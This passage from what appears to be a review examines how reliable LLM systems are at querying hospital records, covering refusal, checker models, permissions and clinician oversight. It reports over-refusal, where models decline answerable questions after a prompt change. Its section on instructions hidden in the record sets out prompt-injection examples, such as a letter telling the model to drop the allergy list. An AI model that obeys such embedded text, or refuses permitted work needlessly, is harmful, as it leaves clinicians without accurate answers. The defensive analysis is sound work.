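It is also unclear how Sentinel would work with current models. Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o and four smaller models, all much weaker than those of late 2026. A stronger agent should pass the delivery threshold more often, but its remaining errors may be harder to spot. The classifier was best at detecting wrong answers from the two least accurate agents, whose transcripts were full of failed queries and quick fabrications. GPT-4o's mistakes looked much more like its successes.

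### Do newer models refuse better?

Newer models have improved at refusing unanswerable questions, though the tests differ too much to measure the progress exactly. Al Attrach and colleagues gave 100 unanswerable questions from the 2024 competition to gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from August 2025, working through M3. It refused 69. In 12 cases it ran a valid query and gave the result a false label. For example, when asked for invoice numbers, which the database does not hold, it returned billing event identifiers as if they were invoice numbers. In 15 cases it answered from general medical knowledge, for instance by listing the side effects of propofol. Such an answer may be correct, but a doctor could mistake it for information from the patient's record.

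Claude Haiku 5.5 did better in tests by Sullutrone and colleagues, which used general databases. It correctly explained what was missing for about nine in ten unanswerable questions. A group of three other models had also failed to answer these questions with SQL, so some may be answerable after all.

Models can also be worse at declining unanswerable questions when the record is long. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) tested four models on 1,500 questions about facts that nobody had stated, using dialogues built from hospital records. Claude Sonnet declined 93% of the questions when it saw only the last visit and 75% when it saw the full history. Claude Haiku fell from 99% to 91%, and the other two models also got worse. A longer record contains more material that resembles an answer. This is a reason to test refusal on full-length charts. The result does not show that hospitals should load less data,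 because a short extract would also leave out true answers.

Ambiguous questions remain the bigger weakness, and the models that check queries in SCARE also struggle with them. Sullutrone and colleagues tested ten models, which classified about half of the ambiguous questions as answerable. After making that mistake, Claude Haiku 5.5 asked the user for clarification in only 3% of conversations. When the researchers told it the type of question, it asked in 60% of the same cases.

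Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) show in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* that models miss second readings they could compute. They wrote 204 sets of three requests, in which one request left a choice open and the other two each specified one reading. Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both readings of the open request in 58% of the sets where it could compute both. GPT-6 Sol did so in 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 31% and GPT-6 Luna in 15%. The models almost never raised a choice that the wording had already settled.

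Counting records instead of patients can greatly change a medical answer. One question in the BIRD benchmark asks how many people with a normal liver enzyme level were male. The reference query counts 1,924 laboratory records, while all four models counted 45 patients. A doctor would surely want the number of patients, but BIRD marked the models' answers wrong.

### Asking back or showing both answers

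When a system does ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question, its accuracy can improve greatly. In one of the two datasets that Sullutrone and colleagues built, models' accuracy on ambiguous questions was 20% when they had to answer at once. It rose to 65% when they could ask the user and were told the type of question, and to 72% when they were given the intended meaning in advance. One question to the user was usually enough. The users were simulated by other models, which had the exact intended meaning and answered cooperatively.

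*Beyond Correctness* (2026) found that agents often failed to ask clarification questions that they had marked as relevant. Its remedy is to keep the questions in a list outside the model and prevent the agent from submitting its final SQL until it has dealt with every one.

The opposite risk is that the system asks for clarification too often. *Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by running a query for each reading of the question and asking the user only if the results differ. Suppose a doctor asks how much paracetamol Anna Berg has had today. If she had no doses yesterday, the total since midnight and the total for the last 24 hours are the same, so the system need not ask which one the doctor means.

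If the totals differ, the system can show both: "2,000 mg since midnight, 3,000 mg in the last 24 hours." Xu and colleagues tested a similar method, in which the model lists the possible readings and then answers each one separately. The share of ambiguous requests for which it returned every reading was 63 percentage points higher than when the model gave one answer, with no loss of precision on clear requests. It also saved 35 to 41 user turns per 100 requests compared with asking a clarifying question. For a busy clinician, this looks like the better default when there are two or three readings with short answers. A question like "recent high blood pressure cases" has too many readings to list, so the system has to ask. However, the study used simulated users who always recognised the reading they meant, whereas a tired doctor may take the first number.

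### What refusal costs

None of these studies had clinicians use a system that refuses some questions, so the evidence is indirect and does not show what refusal rate would make them stop using it.

Models often decline the wrong questions. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) tested 13 models with different examples in the prompt. Adding an example of an unanswerable question led the models to decline 272 answerable questions that they had answered before. Their earlier answers to those questions had scored 0.70 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1 for agreement with the reference, compared with 0.75 for the questions they still answered. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so the models had become more cautious without becoming much more selective. A hospital that adds "say if you are not sure" to a prompt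 should check which questions the model stops answering.

Even well-chosen refusals can make a system less useful, because a system that refuses the hard questions mainly answers those that a clinician could look up quickly. Suppose that 55% of a doctor's questions take 30 seconds to look up and the other 45% take 5 minutes. Without the system, the average question takes about 152 seconds. If the system answers all the easy questions and refuses all the hard ones, and typing a question and reading the reply takes 20 seconds, the average rises to 155 seconds. The doctor saves no time even if every answer is correct. These figures are invented, but they show that coverage is a poor measure of usefulness unless it is considered alongside the time that each answer saves. A refusal that opens the right part of the chart would save some of the lookup time.

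Clinicians may also reword a refused question until the system answers it. If a filter stops 90% of wrong answers, and each rewording produces another wrong answer with an independent chance of passing, there is a 41% chance that at least one wrong answer will get through in five attempts (1 − 0.9^5). This risk is realistic, because the Finnish cancer study found that wording alone could turn a correct answer into a clinically significant error. When a hospital measures its error rate, it should therefore count a series of rewordings as one question, and treat an answer that follows several refusals as less reliable than one given at the first attempt.

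## What checks can stand between the model and the patient database?

A confidence threshold only estimates whether a query is right. Other checks examine the query or restrict what it can do. A second language model can catch errors of meaning, but it also makes some correct queries wrong, and on a system that is already accurate it can introduce more errors than it fixes. Software rules and database permissions are more predictable, but they don't stop a permitted query that answers the wrong question.

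### A second model as checker

SCARE is the main test of this idea on patient records. Lee, Chay and Choi collected 4,200 questions about MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and eICU, each with an SQL query that a text-to-SQL system had proposed. The items form four groups of 1,050, and the checker must work out which group it faces:

| Question | Proposed query | What the checker should do |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct | Keep it |
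| Answerable | Wrong | Correct it |
| Ambiguous | Any | Ask the user for clarification |
| Unanswerable | Any | Reject the question |

The main tests used Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model from 2025. In the simplest design, the model classified each question, then checked the SQL only for questions it had classified as answerable. This design kept 80.4% of the correct queries, mostly because it rejected answerable questions at the first step. A single prompt for both steps kept 97.9% but identified only 31.6% of the ambiguous questions.

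The best mixed method passed the first step's verdict and reasons to the prompt that checked the query. Another prompt then reviewed the output and could trigger another attempt. The method kept 95.9% of the correct queries, corrected 53.8% of the wrong ones and recognised 86.8% of the unanswerable questions. It recognised only 39.0% of the ambiguous questions, so most of them still reached the database as queries.

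Success also depended on the kind of error. Lee, Chay and Choi broke the results down for four basic methods, though not for the mixed ones. These are the rates for the best of the four, in which the model criticised its own output and tried again:

| Fault in the query | Corrected |
|---|---|
| Wrong join or grouping | 58.8% |
| Wrong table or column | 55.1% |
| Wrong search value | 50.7% |
| Other small faults, such as unneeded rounding | 42.0% |
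| Faults in the overall logic | 30.8% |

The order of difficulty was the same for all four methods. When the whole logic was wrong, the models often did not follow written guidance, such as an instruction to use a patient's earliest diagnosis, or used diagnosis codes that did not exist.

### When a checker makes things worse

Suppose that 95% of the queries are right before the check. A thousand answerable questions then bring 950 right queries and 50 wrong ones, and the best mixed method handles them as follows:

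- Of the 950 right queries, 95.9% stay right (911), 1.9% come out wrong (18), and the checker refuses 2.2% (21).
- Of the 50 wrong queries, 53.8% come out right (27), 40.2% stay wrong (20), and the checker refuses 6.0% (3).

The refusal rates come from how often the checker returned any SQL for an answerable question, which was 97.8% of the time when the proposed query was right and 94.0% when it was wrong. Adding the checker therefore lowers right answers from 95% to 93.8% and delivered errors from 5% to 3.8%, and the system refuses the remaining 2.4%. Almost half of the delivered errors are correct queries that the checker made wrong.

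The checker loses 4.1% of the right queries and repairs 53.8% of the wrong ones, so it increases the number of right answers only when less than 92.9% of the incoming queries are right. Above 96.9%, it also increases the number of wrong answers delivered, because the right queries it breaks outnumber the wrong ones it repairs or refuses. If 72.4% of the queries were right, as for the best system on SCARE's MIMIC-IV questions, the checker would raise right answers to about 84% and cut wrong ones from 27.6% to about 12.5%.

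A checker that corrects more wrong queries can still lead to more wrong answers. One GPT-5 mini method corrected 68.1% of wrong queries and identified 68.5% of ambiguous questions, but preserved only 93.2% of correct queries. On the same thousand questions, it would deliver 59 wrong answers, more than the system delivers without a checker.

A hospital can avoid this by denying the checker the power to replace an answer. The software runs both the original query and the checker's version, and delivers the answer only if the two results match. The table applies this rule to the published rates:

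| Per 1,000 answerable questions | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 950 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash rewrites queries | 938 | 38 | 24 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, results must match | 911 | at most 20 | at least 69 |
| GPT-5 mini rewrites queries | 919 | 59 | 22 |
| GPT-5 mini, results must match | 885 | at most 14 | at least 101 |

With Gemini-2.5-Flash, the matching rule beats rewriting on the Reliability Score at any penalty above about 1.5. All these figures depend on incoming errors resembling those in SCARE, which came from older and weaker systems. The few errors a strong system makes may be harder to spot, so a hospital needs to measure its checker's performance on its own queries and recalculate the figures.

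*Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (Dehkalani, Shankaran and colleagues, 2026) describes CLEAR-Med, a system built for a research table of 532 newborns with brain injury from lack of oxygen. ChatGPT writes the SQL query, software applies fixed checks, and Claude, a model from a different company, reviews the question, the query, the result and the draft answer. Claude can accept the answer, refuse it or send it back once for a new query, but it can't supply a number of its own. If the second attempt also fails, the system refuses to answer. The researchers have not yet measured how well Claude's review works. Without it, ChatGPT got 83 of 125 answers right, including all 25 counts but only 9 of 30 comparisons between groups.

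A checker of this kind can't protect the database. Lee, Chay and Choi describe a layer that acts before the query runs, but their prompts include the query's result, so the query has already run by the time the layer acts. An earlier check has to block any query that could damage the database or expose data.

### Rules that read the query

Software can check a SQL query before it runs by parsing it into parts, such as tables, joins and conditions, and testing those parts against rules. Under the rules for company data in *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026), tables and columns must exist, joins must follow approved paths, required filters must be present, and a count of orders must count each order once.

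Such rules are easy to write for a hospital database. A rule that patient counts must use `count(DISTINCT subject_id)` catches the query that counted admissions instead of people. A rule against summing doses across a join to another table catches the paracetamol total of 6,000 mg. But these rules miss a query that uses ASC instead of DESC, or one that looks for a dose in the table of orders, because either query would be valid for a different question.

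Checking only that a query runs does almost nothing to catch wrong queries. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) measured how well various signals separate right queries from wrong ones in the BIRD benchmark, scoring each signal by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right query above a randomly chosen wrong one. Whether the query ran and returned rows scored exactly 0.5, no better than guessing. *Generating Querying Code from Text for Multi-Modal Electronic Health Record* (2025) reports a similar result for health records. Removing the code checker from its system lowered accuracy only slightly, because most queries already ran, while removing the module that matched medical terms to table entries lowered it the most.

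Narrow warning signs do better, but they miss most errors. *SQLens* (2025) tested 14 of them on queries from one text-to-SQL system. The sign for abnormal results flagged 40 queries, all of them wrong. The sign that caught the most errors, an inefficient set of joins, was right about only 62% of the queries it flagged, so a system that refused all of those queries would lose many good answers.

Combining many signals has not solved the problem. *TraceSQL* (Shukla, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) trained a small classifier on 67 signals, ten of them read directly from the parsed query and many of the others supplied by language models. On general databases, it scored 0.645 on the same scale. That score is too low for the classifier to decide which answers a clinician sees, though the separate signals can help developers find out why a query failed.

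### Approved views and definitions

A view is a stored query that behaves like a table. The hospital's data specialists write it once, test it, and give the model access to the view instead of the raw table. This one covers Anna Berg's creatinine results:

```
CREATE VIEW creatinine_checked AS
SELECT patient_id, stay_id, taken_at,
  CASE unit
    WHEN 'mg/dL' THEN value
    WHEN 'µmol/L' THEN value / 88.4
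  END AS mg_dl
FROM lab_results
WHERE test = 'creatinine'
AND status IN ('final', 'corrected');
```

The view converts the units and excludes the cancelled result, so the model can no longer return 106 or 4.8. It can still leave out the filter for the current stay and return January's 2.1. A parsing rule can catch this omission by rejecting any query on the view that specifies neither a stay nor a start date.

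Views can also miss results. If the laboratory starts reporting creatinine in a third unit, neither line of the conversion applies, so the view returns an empty value and a search for the highest value skips it without warning. The view therefore needs to alert its owner to any unit the conversion does not cover.

A larger set of such definitions forms a semantic layer, which *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes as a formal mapping from users' concepts to the database, with approved definitions and limits on joins and filters. Some systems enforce the layer through software, and others only paste the definitions into the prompt. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), whose company, Cube, sells semantic-layer software, gave three models 100 questions about a retail database. Adding four kilobytes of written definitions to the prompt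 raised accuracy from 45.5–50.5% to about 68%, which left about a third of the answers wrong.

Hospital definitions are also hard to complete. *Bootstrapping Semantic Layer from Execution for Text-to-SQL* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) tests a system called GATE on 47 questions about real hospital data. GATE runs small trial queries to find out how the database stores something before it writes its final query. In one case the word "eosinophil", a type of white blood cell, matched two laboratory measurements that peaked on different dates. An approved definition would have settled which measurement to use if somebody had foreseen the ambiguity. GATE reached 55.2% accuracy, which was better than the three systems it was compared with but far too low for clinical use.

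### Tested templates

A stricter approach prevents the model from writing SQL. Specialists write and test a query template for each common question, and the model chooses a template and fills in the patient, drug or dates. The fixed tools at Keio University Hospital work this way.

A fixed set of query templates is difficult to make broad enough to cover users' questions. In *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?*, Li, Mimno and Jo (2026) reduced 20,489 queries on 376 general databases to their structure. About 600 structures covered 70% of the queries, but covering 90% took 2,565. These structures leave out the names of tables and columns, so each could stand for many clinical queries. A single hospital's questions may be less varied. EHRSQL needs only 174 templates for its answerable questions, though its makers had first discarded many others.

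Templates remove errors in SQL, but the model still chooses the template. If it picks "latest order" for a question about the last dose, the query runs without error and returns the wrong answer. Each template also needs tests on awkward data. *SpotIt* (2025) describes software that searches for a database on which two queries give different results. In one example, both queries returned 2 on the benchmark's own data but were not equivalent, because the table allowed duplicate entries. A hospital could use this method to compare each template with a version written by a second specialist.

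*FD-NL2SQL* (Roy Chowdhury, Anvekar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for querying cancer-trial data in which the model writes its own SQL, but first sees similar questions paired with SQL that experts have verified. The system adds clinicians' corrections to this collection of examples once they are approved. It also generates variants of the collected queries and keeps those that return rows, which is a poor test of correctness because wrong queries can return rows too.

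### Limits on rows and time

Lee, Kim and Hwang stopped each query after 25 seconds and capped its result at 10,000 rows. Such limits protect a busy database and also catch some errors. If a query leaves out the condition that links patients to their laboratory results, the database pairs every patient with every result, so 500 patients and 40,000 results produce 20 million rows. But if the query only counts those rows, it returns a single number and the row limit has no effect.

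Limiting the number of records passed to the model can also cause errors. If a patient has 400 potassium results and the software passes only the first 150 to the model, the model may report the highest of the 150 as the highest ever. When a query finds more records than the limit allows, the software should return an error, or at least tell both the model and the user that the list is incomplete.

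### Independent queries that must agree

Two of the EHRSQL 2024 teams answered only when separate queries agreed, and a hospital could do the same. Suppose two systems are each wrong on 5% of questions. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.25% of questions. If the second repeats the first one's wrong answer half the time, they agree on a wrong answer for 2.5% of questions, ten times as many.

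Different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option substantially more often than the one-third expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so comparing answers across models may become less useful as models improve. Checking whether one model gives consistent answers is also weak. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, agreement among the results of repeated queries scored 0.613 as a predictor of correctness, where 0.5 is chance.

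Checking an answer against a different data source is more independent than checking it with a second model. When M3 reported 44 current patients instead of 1, a comparison with a hospital's bed-management system would have immediately exposed the mistake, because that system does not rely on missing dates of death to identify who is in hospital. Few questions have a second source like this, so the check suits a short list of questions that are asked often or where a wrong answer would be dangerous.

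### Accounts and permissions

The checks so far concern wrong answers, while permissions limit what the system can do. The simplest restriction is a read-only database account. If the model writes a query that deletes a table, the database rejects it regardless of the prompt.

*FastOMOP* (Moeller-Grell, Shenzhang and colleagues, 2026) puts these checks in a separate program between the model and the database. The model can reach the data only through two read-only tools, and the program checks every query against rules and a list of approved tables. The researchers sent it 20 forbidden requests, such as deleting records or returning every patient's name and date of birth, and the program blocked all 20. With only 20 tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, and the researchers call for larger tests with more varied attacks.

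They also conclude that the reliability problem comes from how systems are built, not from the models' ability. Their results support only part of this. On data from an English hospital trust, the system blocked everything it should have but still got half of its 30 questions about single drugs wrong.

Read-only access can still let a user see too much. If the system queries the database through one account with access to every record, a receptionist could ask it for psychiatric notes that the record system would not show them. Stanford's ChatEHR avoids this by inheriting the user's credentials from the record system, as Stanford HAI describes, and a single gateway authorizes all calls to language models.

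Writing the access rules into the prompt does not work. In Pillai's tests on invented car-dealer data, a model that had the approved definitions but no enforced access policy broke the users' access limits on 35–47% of questions. When the policy was supplied and enforced, none of the models tested broke the limits. That result is partly guaranteed by the test design, because the software that enforced the rules also scored them. GROUND also used about five times as many tokens as plain text-to-SQL. But the difference in violations is large, and a database can apply the same limits itself by filtering the rows each user may see.

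### One chart at a time

The same method can prevent wrong-patient answers. Ordinary software can get the open chart's patient number from the record system and add it to every request, so the model has no way to supply one. To look up Anna Berg's potassium, the agent specifies only potassium and a date range, and the software sends `Observation?patient=101` with those filters. The software also rejects any request that names another patient. *FHIRPath-QA* (2026) similarly assumes that patients looking up their own records are identified by their login, not by the question.

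The answer should still show the patient's name and date of birth, because the wrong chart may be open. The lock can also fail when a clinician moves to the next patient and continues the same conversation, because the first patient's results are still in the model's context, so a new chart needs a new conversation. The lock also cannot detect a letter filed in the wrong record. Questions about groups of patients need a separate mode with its own permissions, since no single chart applies to them.

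### Less data, and small numbers

A system can also limit what the model sees. In *TempoQL* (2025), a query system for health records, the model can search a list of concept names and codes but never receives patient data. It writes the query, ordinary software runs it, and the user sees the result directly. This prevents the model from misreporting or leaking a value. But the model also can't look at stored values before writing the final query, as it does in GATE, or answer questions that require reading notes. For most ward questions, it is more practical to give the model only the relevant data, such as the last year's laboratory results for a question about potassium.

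Counts can reveal individuals even when no names appear. Suppose a manager who may not open patient records asks how many people on a ward have HIV, and the answer is 6. The manager then asks how many of them are over 30, and the answer is 5. If the manager knows that only one patient on the ward is aged 30 or under, the two answers reveal that patient's diagnosis. Rounding both answers to the nearest five would prevent this, since both become 5, but hiding counts below five would not, since neither answer is that low. Clinicians who treat these patients need the exact numbers, so the rule has to depend on who is asking.

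### Instructions hidden in the record

Notes, referral letters and patient messages come from many people, some of them outside the hospital. A language model reads them in the same stream of text as its instructions, and nothing reliably marks which sentences are commands and which are data. A sentence in a letter that addresses an AI system can therefore change what the model does, a problem called prompt injection. The text need not be malicious, since a template or a pasted email can contain instructions meant for somebody else.

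A warning in the prompt to ignore instructions found in the record may help, but it depends on the same model that those instructions could mislead. Moeller-Grell and colleagues make this argument about all safeguards inside the model, including filters and self-checks, and it is the main reason to enforce permissions outside the model. If a letter tells the model to fetch another patient's notes, the chart lock refuses the request. If it tells the model to send the record elsewhere, the attempt fails as long as the system has no connection that could transmit the record. An agent that can place orders needs a confirmation screen that ordinary software builds from the order itself, so that the model's text can't disguise what the clinician is approving.

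Permissions can't stop an instruction that the model can follow using only data it is allowed to read. A line in an old letter might say that the allergy list is out of date and that summaries should leave it out. The model is allowed to read both the letter and the list, so its answer may omit a real penicillin allergy without breaking any rule. Software that always displays the allergy table from the database beside the answer at least shows the clinician the entry.

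## Can clinicians catch the errors that remain?

Clinicians miss many of the errors, especially plausible-looking errors and omitted facts. In the studies that measured this, they caught between about a quarter and four-fifths, depending on the kind of error.

The idea that a clinician in the loop makes a system safe is common. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* covered 100 hospital stays and found more errors in the summaries that LLMs wrote, yet concluded that they may be a viable option "after human review". That conclusion rests on four assumptions:

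- The clinician can see the source of the answer.
- The clinician has time to read it. Outpatient doctors already spend nearly half their working day on records and desk work, according to *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*.
- The clinician knows what the answer should contain and so notices a gap.
- The clinician does look, even after fifty correct answers in a row.

### What the screen can show

A system can show the SQL, a plain-language restatement of the query, the rows that the query used, or links to entries in the record. The table compares these four options on a question about one patient and on the group question that M3 got wrong, answering 44 instead of 1.

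| Shown with the answer | "What is Anna Berg's latest potassium?" | "How many current patients are 60 or over?" |
|---|---|---|
| SQL | Complete, but only useful to someone who reads SQL | The same |
| Restatement | "Earliest potassium result" gives away the ASC mistake | "Patients of 60 or over with no date of death" gives away the mistake to a reader who thinks about it |
| Rows | One row with value, unit and time, readable in seconds | 44 rows, which show whom the query counted but not whom it missed |
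| Links | One click to the laboratory result | 44 charts to open |

Clinicians can usually check an answer about one patient fastest by looking at the database rows behind it. If the answer is 6,000 mg of paracetamol because each dose was counted twice, a doctor can see the duplicates in the rows without knowing SQL. For facts in notes, links to the source work better because the reader needs the surrounding text. Either way, ordinary software should display the original data, because a model that misread a value can repeat the mistake when it describes the evidence.

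The restatement has a similar weakness. If an LLM writes it, it may describe what the query was supposed to do rather than what it does. Software can instead build the sentence from the parsed query, but for a 35-line query with another nested inside it, that sentence is about as hard to follow as the SQL.

None of the four works well for a group count. At one minute per chart, checking 44 patients takes 44 minutes and would not find any patients the query left out. Checking a random sample has the same limitation. If 60 randomly chosen patients from a large group all belong there, probably fewer than 5% of the group were wrongly included, but any number could be missing. The person who asked also has to agree with the definition of the group, and nine expert teams working from the same written definition selected very different patients.

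*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that users defer to an algorithm more when its answers are harder to check independently. It also reports that explanations do not reliably help and can increase trust in wrong advice. A data specialist therefore needs to read the query behind any group count before anyone uses the number.

The trials described below tested clinicians on summaries, notes and diagnostic advice, so they do not show how well a doctor who cannot read SQL would judge a restated query. A hospital could measure this by showing staff restatements of both correct and incorrect queries and counting how many of the incorrect ones they reject.

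### The Scout trial

Duke Health in the United States built Scout, which answers questions using a patient's whole record. An LLM plans the search, fetches notes, laboratory values and uploaded documents, and attaches a citation to each claim. Clicking a citation opens the original entry and, for notes, the relevant passage. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, compared Scout with the record system alone.

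Seven senior physicians, one each from nephrology, transplant surgery, oncology, adult cardiology, paediatric cardiology, emergency medicine and psychiatry, each wrote a realistic task, such as preparing a case for a tumour board, and chose ten patients whose charts they knew. The 20 participants were 7 senior doctors, 3 trainees, 3 physician assistants or nurse practitioners, and 7 nurses or other staff. The researchers excluded anyone who already knew the patients. Each participant completed ten cases, five with Scout and five without, for a total of 200. The researchers randomly assigned participants to start with or without Scout. In this crossover design, participants served as their own comparison. When participants used Scout, the researchers told them to verify their work, either in Scout or in the record system.

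The geometric mean time, which a few very long cases distort less than they would an ordinary average, fell 37.6%, from 9.67 minutes to 6.03 (95% confidence interval for the reduction, 31% to 43%). Perceived workload fell from 32.8 to 24.1 on a 100-point scale.

The physician who had written each task then scored the results from 0 to 10 without knowing which ones came from Scout. The researchers had decided in advance to call Scout non-inferior, meaning not meaningfully worse, if the confidence interval for the difference stayed above −0.5. It did on all three measures:

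| Measure | Scout minus record system alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +0.84 | 0.44 to 1.24 |
| Accuracy | +0.20 | −0.20 to 0.61 |
| Relevance | +0.05 | −0.33 to 0.43 |

This is good evidence that people can work faster with a cited answer without producing worse work on average, but it is weaker evidence of safety. Each specialty had only two to six participants, and Duke tested its own product. Only one person scored each result, and that person had also written the task. The scorer knew the patient well, but would probably miss again any fact they had overlooked when choosing the case.

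The averages can also hide a rare severe error. On the accuracy scale, 8 means no clinically significant error and 7 means an error of moderate clinical relevance. If one result in 100 fell from 9 to 0 and ten others rose by a point, the average would go up. Even if none of the 100 results from Scout users contained a severe error, the upper bound on the rate of such errors would be 3% by the rule of three. The uncertainty is larger than that because several participants worked on the same patients.

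The trial did not count how many of Scout's mistakes the participants caught. The researchers checked every claim in Scout's output for five patients by hand. They judged six of the 187 claims unsupported. Two of those were correct but lacked a proper citation, which leaves four wrong claims, or about 2%. One cause was that Scout relied on an old note that a newer one contradicted. Checking the citation does not reveal this mistake, because the link opens a real note that supports the claim.

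The five outputs contained 187 claims, an average of 37 each. If opening a link and reading the passage takes ten seconds, checking all 37 takes over six minutes, longer than the average participant needed for the whole task, so participants probably checked only some of the claims. They rated their own performance slightly worse with Scout than without it, by 4.8 points out of 100. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel more sure of data they find themselves.

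### Why people accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian et al., 2025), a study at NYU Langone Health, is often cited as an example of it in hospital documentation. The study gave ten residents two versions of the "hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay, for 100 admissions. The patient's doctors had written one version and an LLM tool the other, and the residents did not know which was which. They had ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to improve each text.

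The residents changed 31.5% of the LLM's text and 44.8% of the doctors' text. Senior physicians then compared the edited versions, also without knowing who had written the originals. They found fewer false or invented statements in the doctors' version in 52 of 200 comparisons, fewer in the LLM's version in 19, and no difference in 129. Most of the differences were slight. The senior physicians rated the LLM's texts as more complete.

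Less editing could mean the drafts were better or the residents let errors through. The study can't show which, because nobody counted the errors before editing. Small and colleagues list automation bias as one possible cause of the extra errors, alongside the prompt, the way the software processed the notes and the study design. The LLM's drafts were also a quarter longer, so the residents had more text to check in the same three minutes. The tool used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and summarized summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Newer models can take in more text, so they don't need to do this. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the hospital has since linked every fact in the summaries to its source note.

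Studies that plant errors give a clearer answer, because the researchers know which errors there were to find. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received the original advice, and half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the group given the original advice and 73.3% in the group given the errors, an adjusted difference of 14 points. That difference is averaged over all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

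Warnings can recover part of the loss. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light calculated from the judgements of three LLMs from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

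The same traffic light would be less useful on a ward, where errors are much rarer. Suppose it flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. When half the answers are wrong, as in the trial, about 89% of the flags are correct. When 1% are wrong, 1,000 answers produce 8 correct flags and 99 false ones. Doctors who see about twelve false alarms for every real one will probably start ignoring the flags.

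Experience only partly protects clinicians from accepting a system's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists read 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The study did not involve an LLM, but a doctor using a mostly accurate query system builds up trust in the same way.

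Whether clinicians catch an error depends at least as much on the kind of error as on the reader. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a randomised trial in a children's emergency department where an LLM drafted the discharge documents for 58 of the patients analysed. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, removing 18 of 22 unsupported additions but catching only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations. An invented symptom stands out to a doctor who has just seen the child, but a wrong expansion is easier to miss because it can also be a real diagnosis. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis. The trial's raters judged that none of the discrepancies in the final records had serious consequences.

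If a system gives 50 wrong answers per 1,000, about 9 remain when clinicians catch 18 of every 22, and about 36 remain when they catch 6 of every 22. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, so it is easier to notice than a wrong potassium value, which reads like any other.

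### What a citation cannot show

Citations help a reader check what an answer contains, but not find what it leaves out. Suppose a doctor asks for a summary of a patient's history before prescribing an antibiotic. The system lists the patient's diagnoses, current drugs and latest results, each with a correct link, but omits a note that the patient's throat swelled after taking penicillin. The doctor could open every link and find no mistake. To discover the omission, the doctor would have to search the rest of the chart, which is the work the system was supposed to save.

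Omissions are common in LLM summaries. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations (statements that the record does not support). Stanford (2026) describes one of its own summaries that correctly stated that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the treatment course was already complete and that the oral drug was meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. One physician thought this omission was likely to cause moderate harm, but independent reviewers saw no risk.

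Editing can itself remove facts. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports a Korean study in which six emergency physicians edited LLM drafts of discharge notes. The edited notes scored 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.34 for the unedited drafts.

Unaided clinicians find about half of the omissions in a summary at best. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, measured a detection rate of 50.4% in 75 reviews by clinicians with the source text in front of them. When software highlighted source sentences likely to be missing from the summary, clinicians found 60.3% themselves. Clinicians and software together caught 79.0%, so clinicians apparently passed over some omissions that the software had highlighted. The highlighting did not make review take longer. But on discharge summaries drawn from several notes, the software had to highlight about two-thirds of all source sentences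 to meet its safety target, which leaves clinicians with most of the notes to read.

A second LLM is a poor substitute for clinician review. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed, added or altered a fact in consultation notes and measured how often an LLM judge scored the changed note below the original, where 0.5 is chance. Eight versions of the judge did so at rates of 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for removed ones, seemingly because a missing fact gives the model no text to examine. Physicians do not show the same gap, but mainly because they miss most errors of both kinds. In a study of AI-drafted patient messages that Fox and colleagues cite, reviewing physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors and a similar share of the planted omissions.

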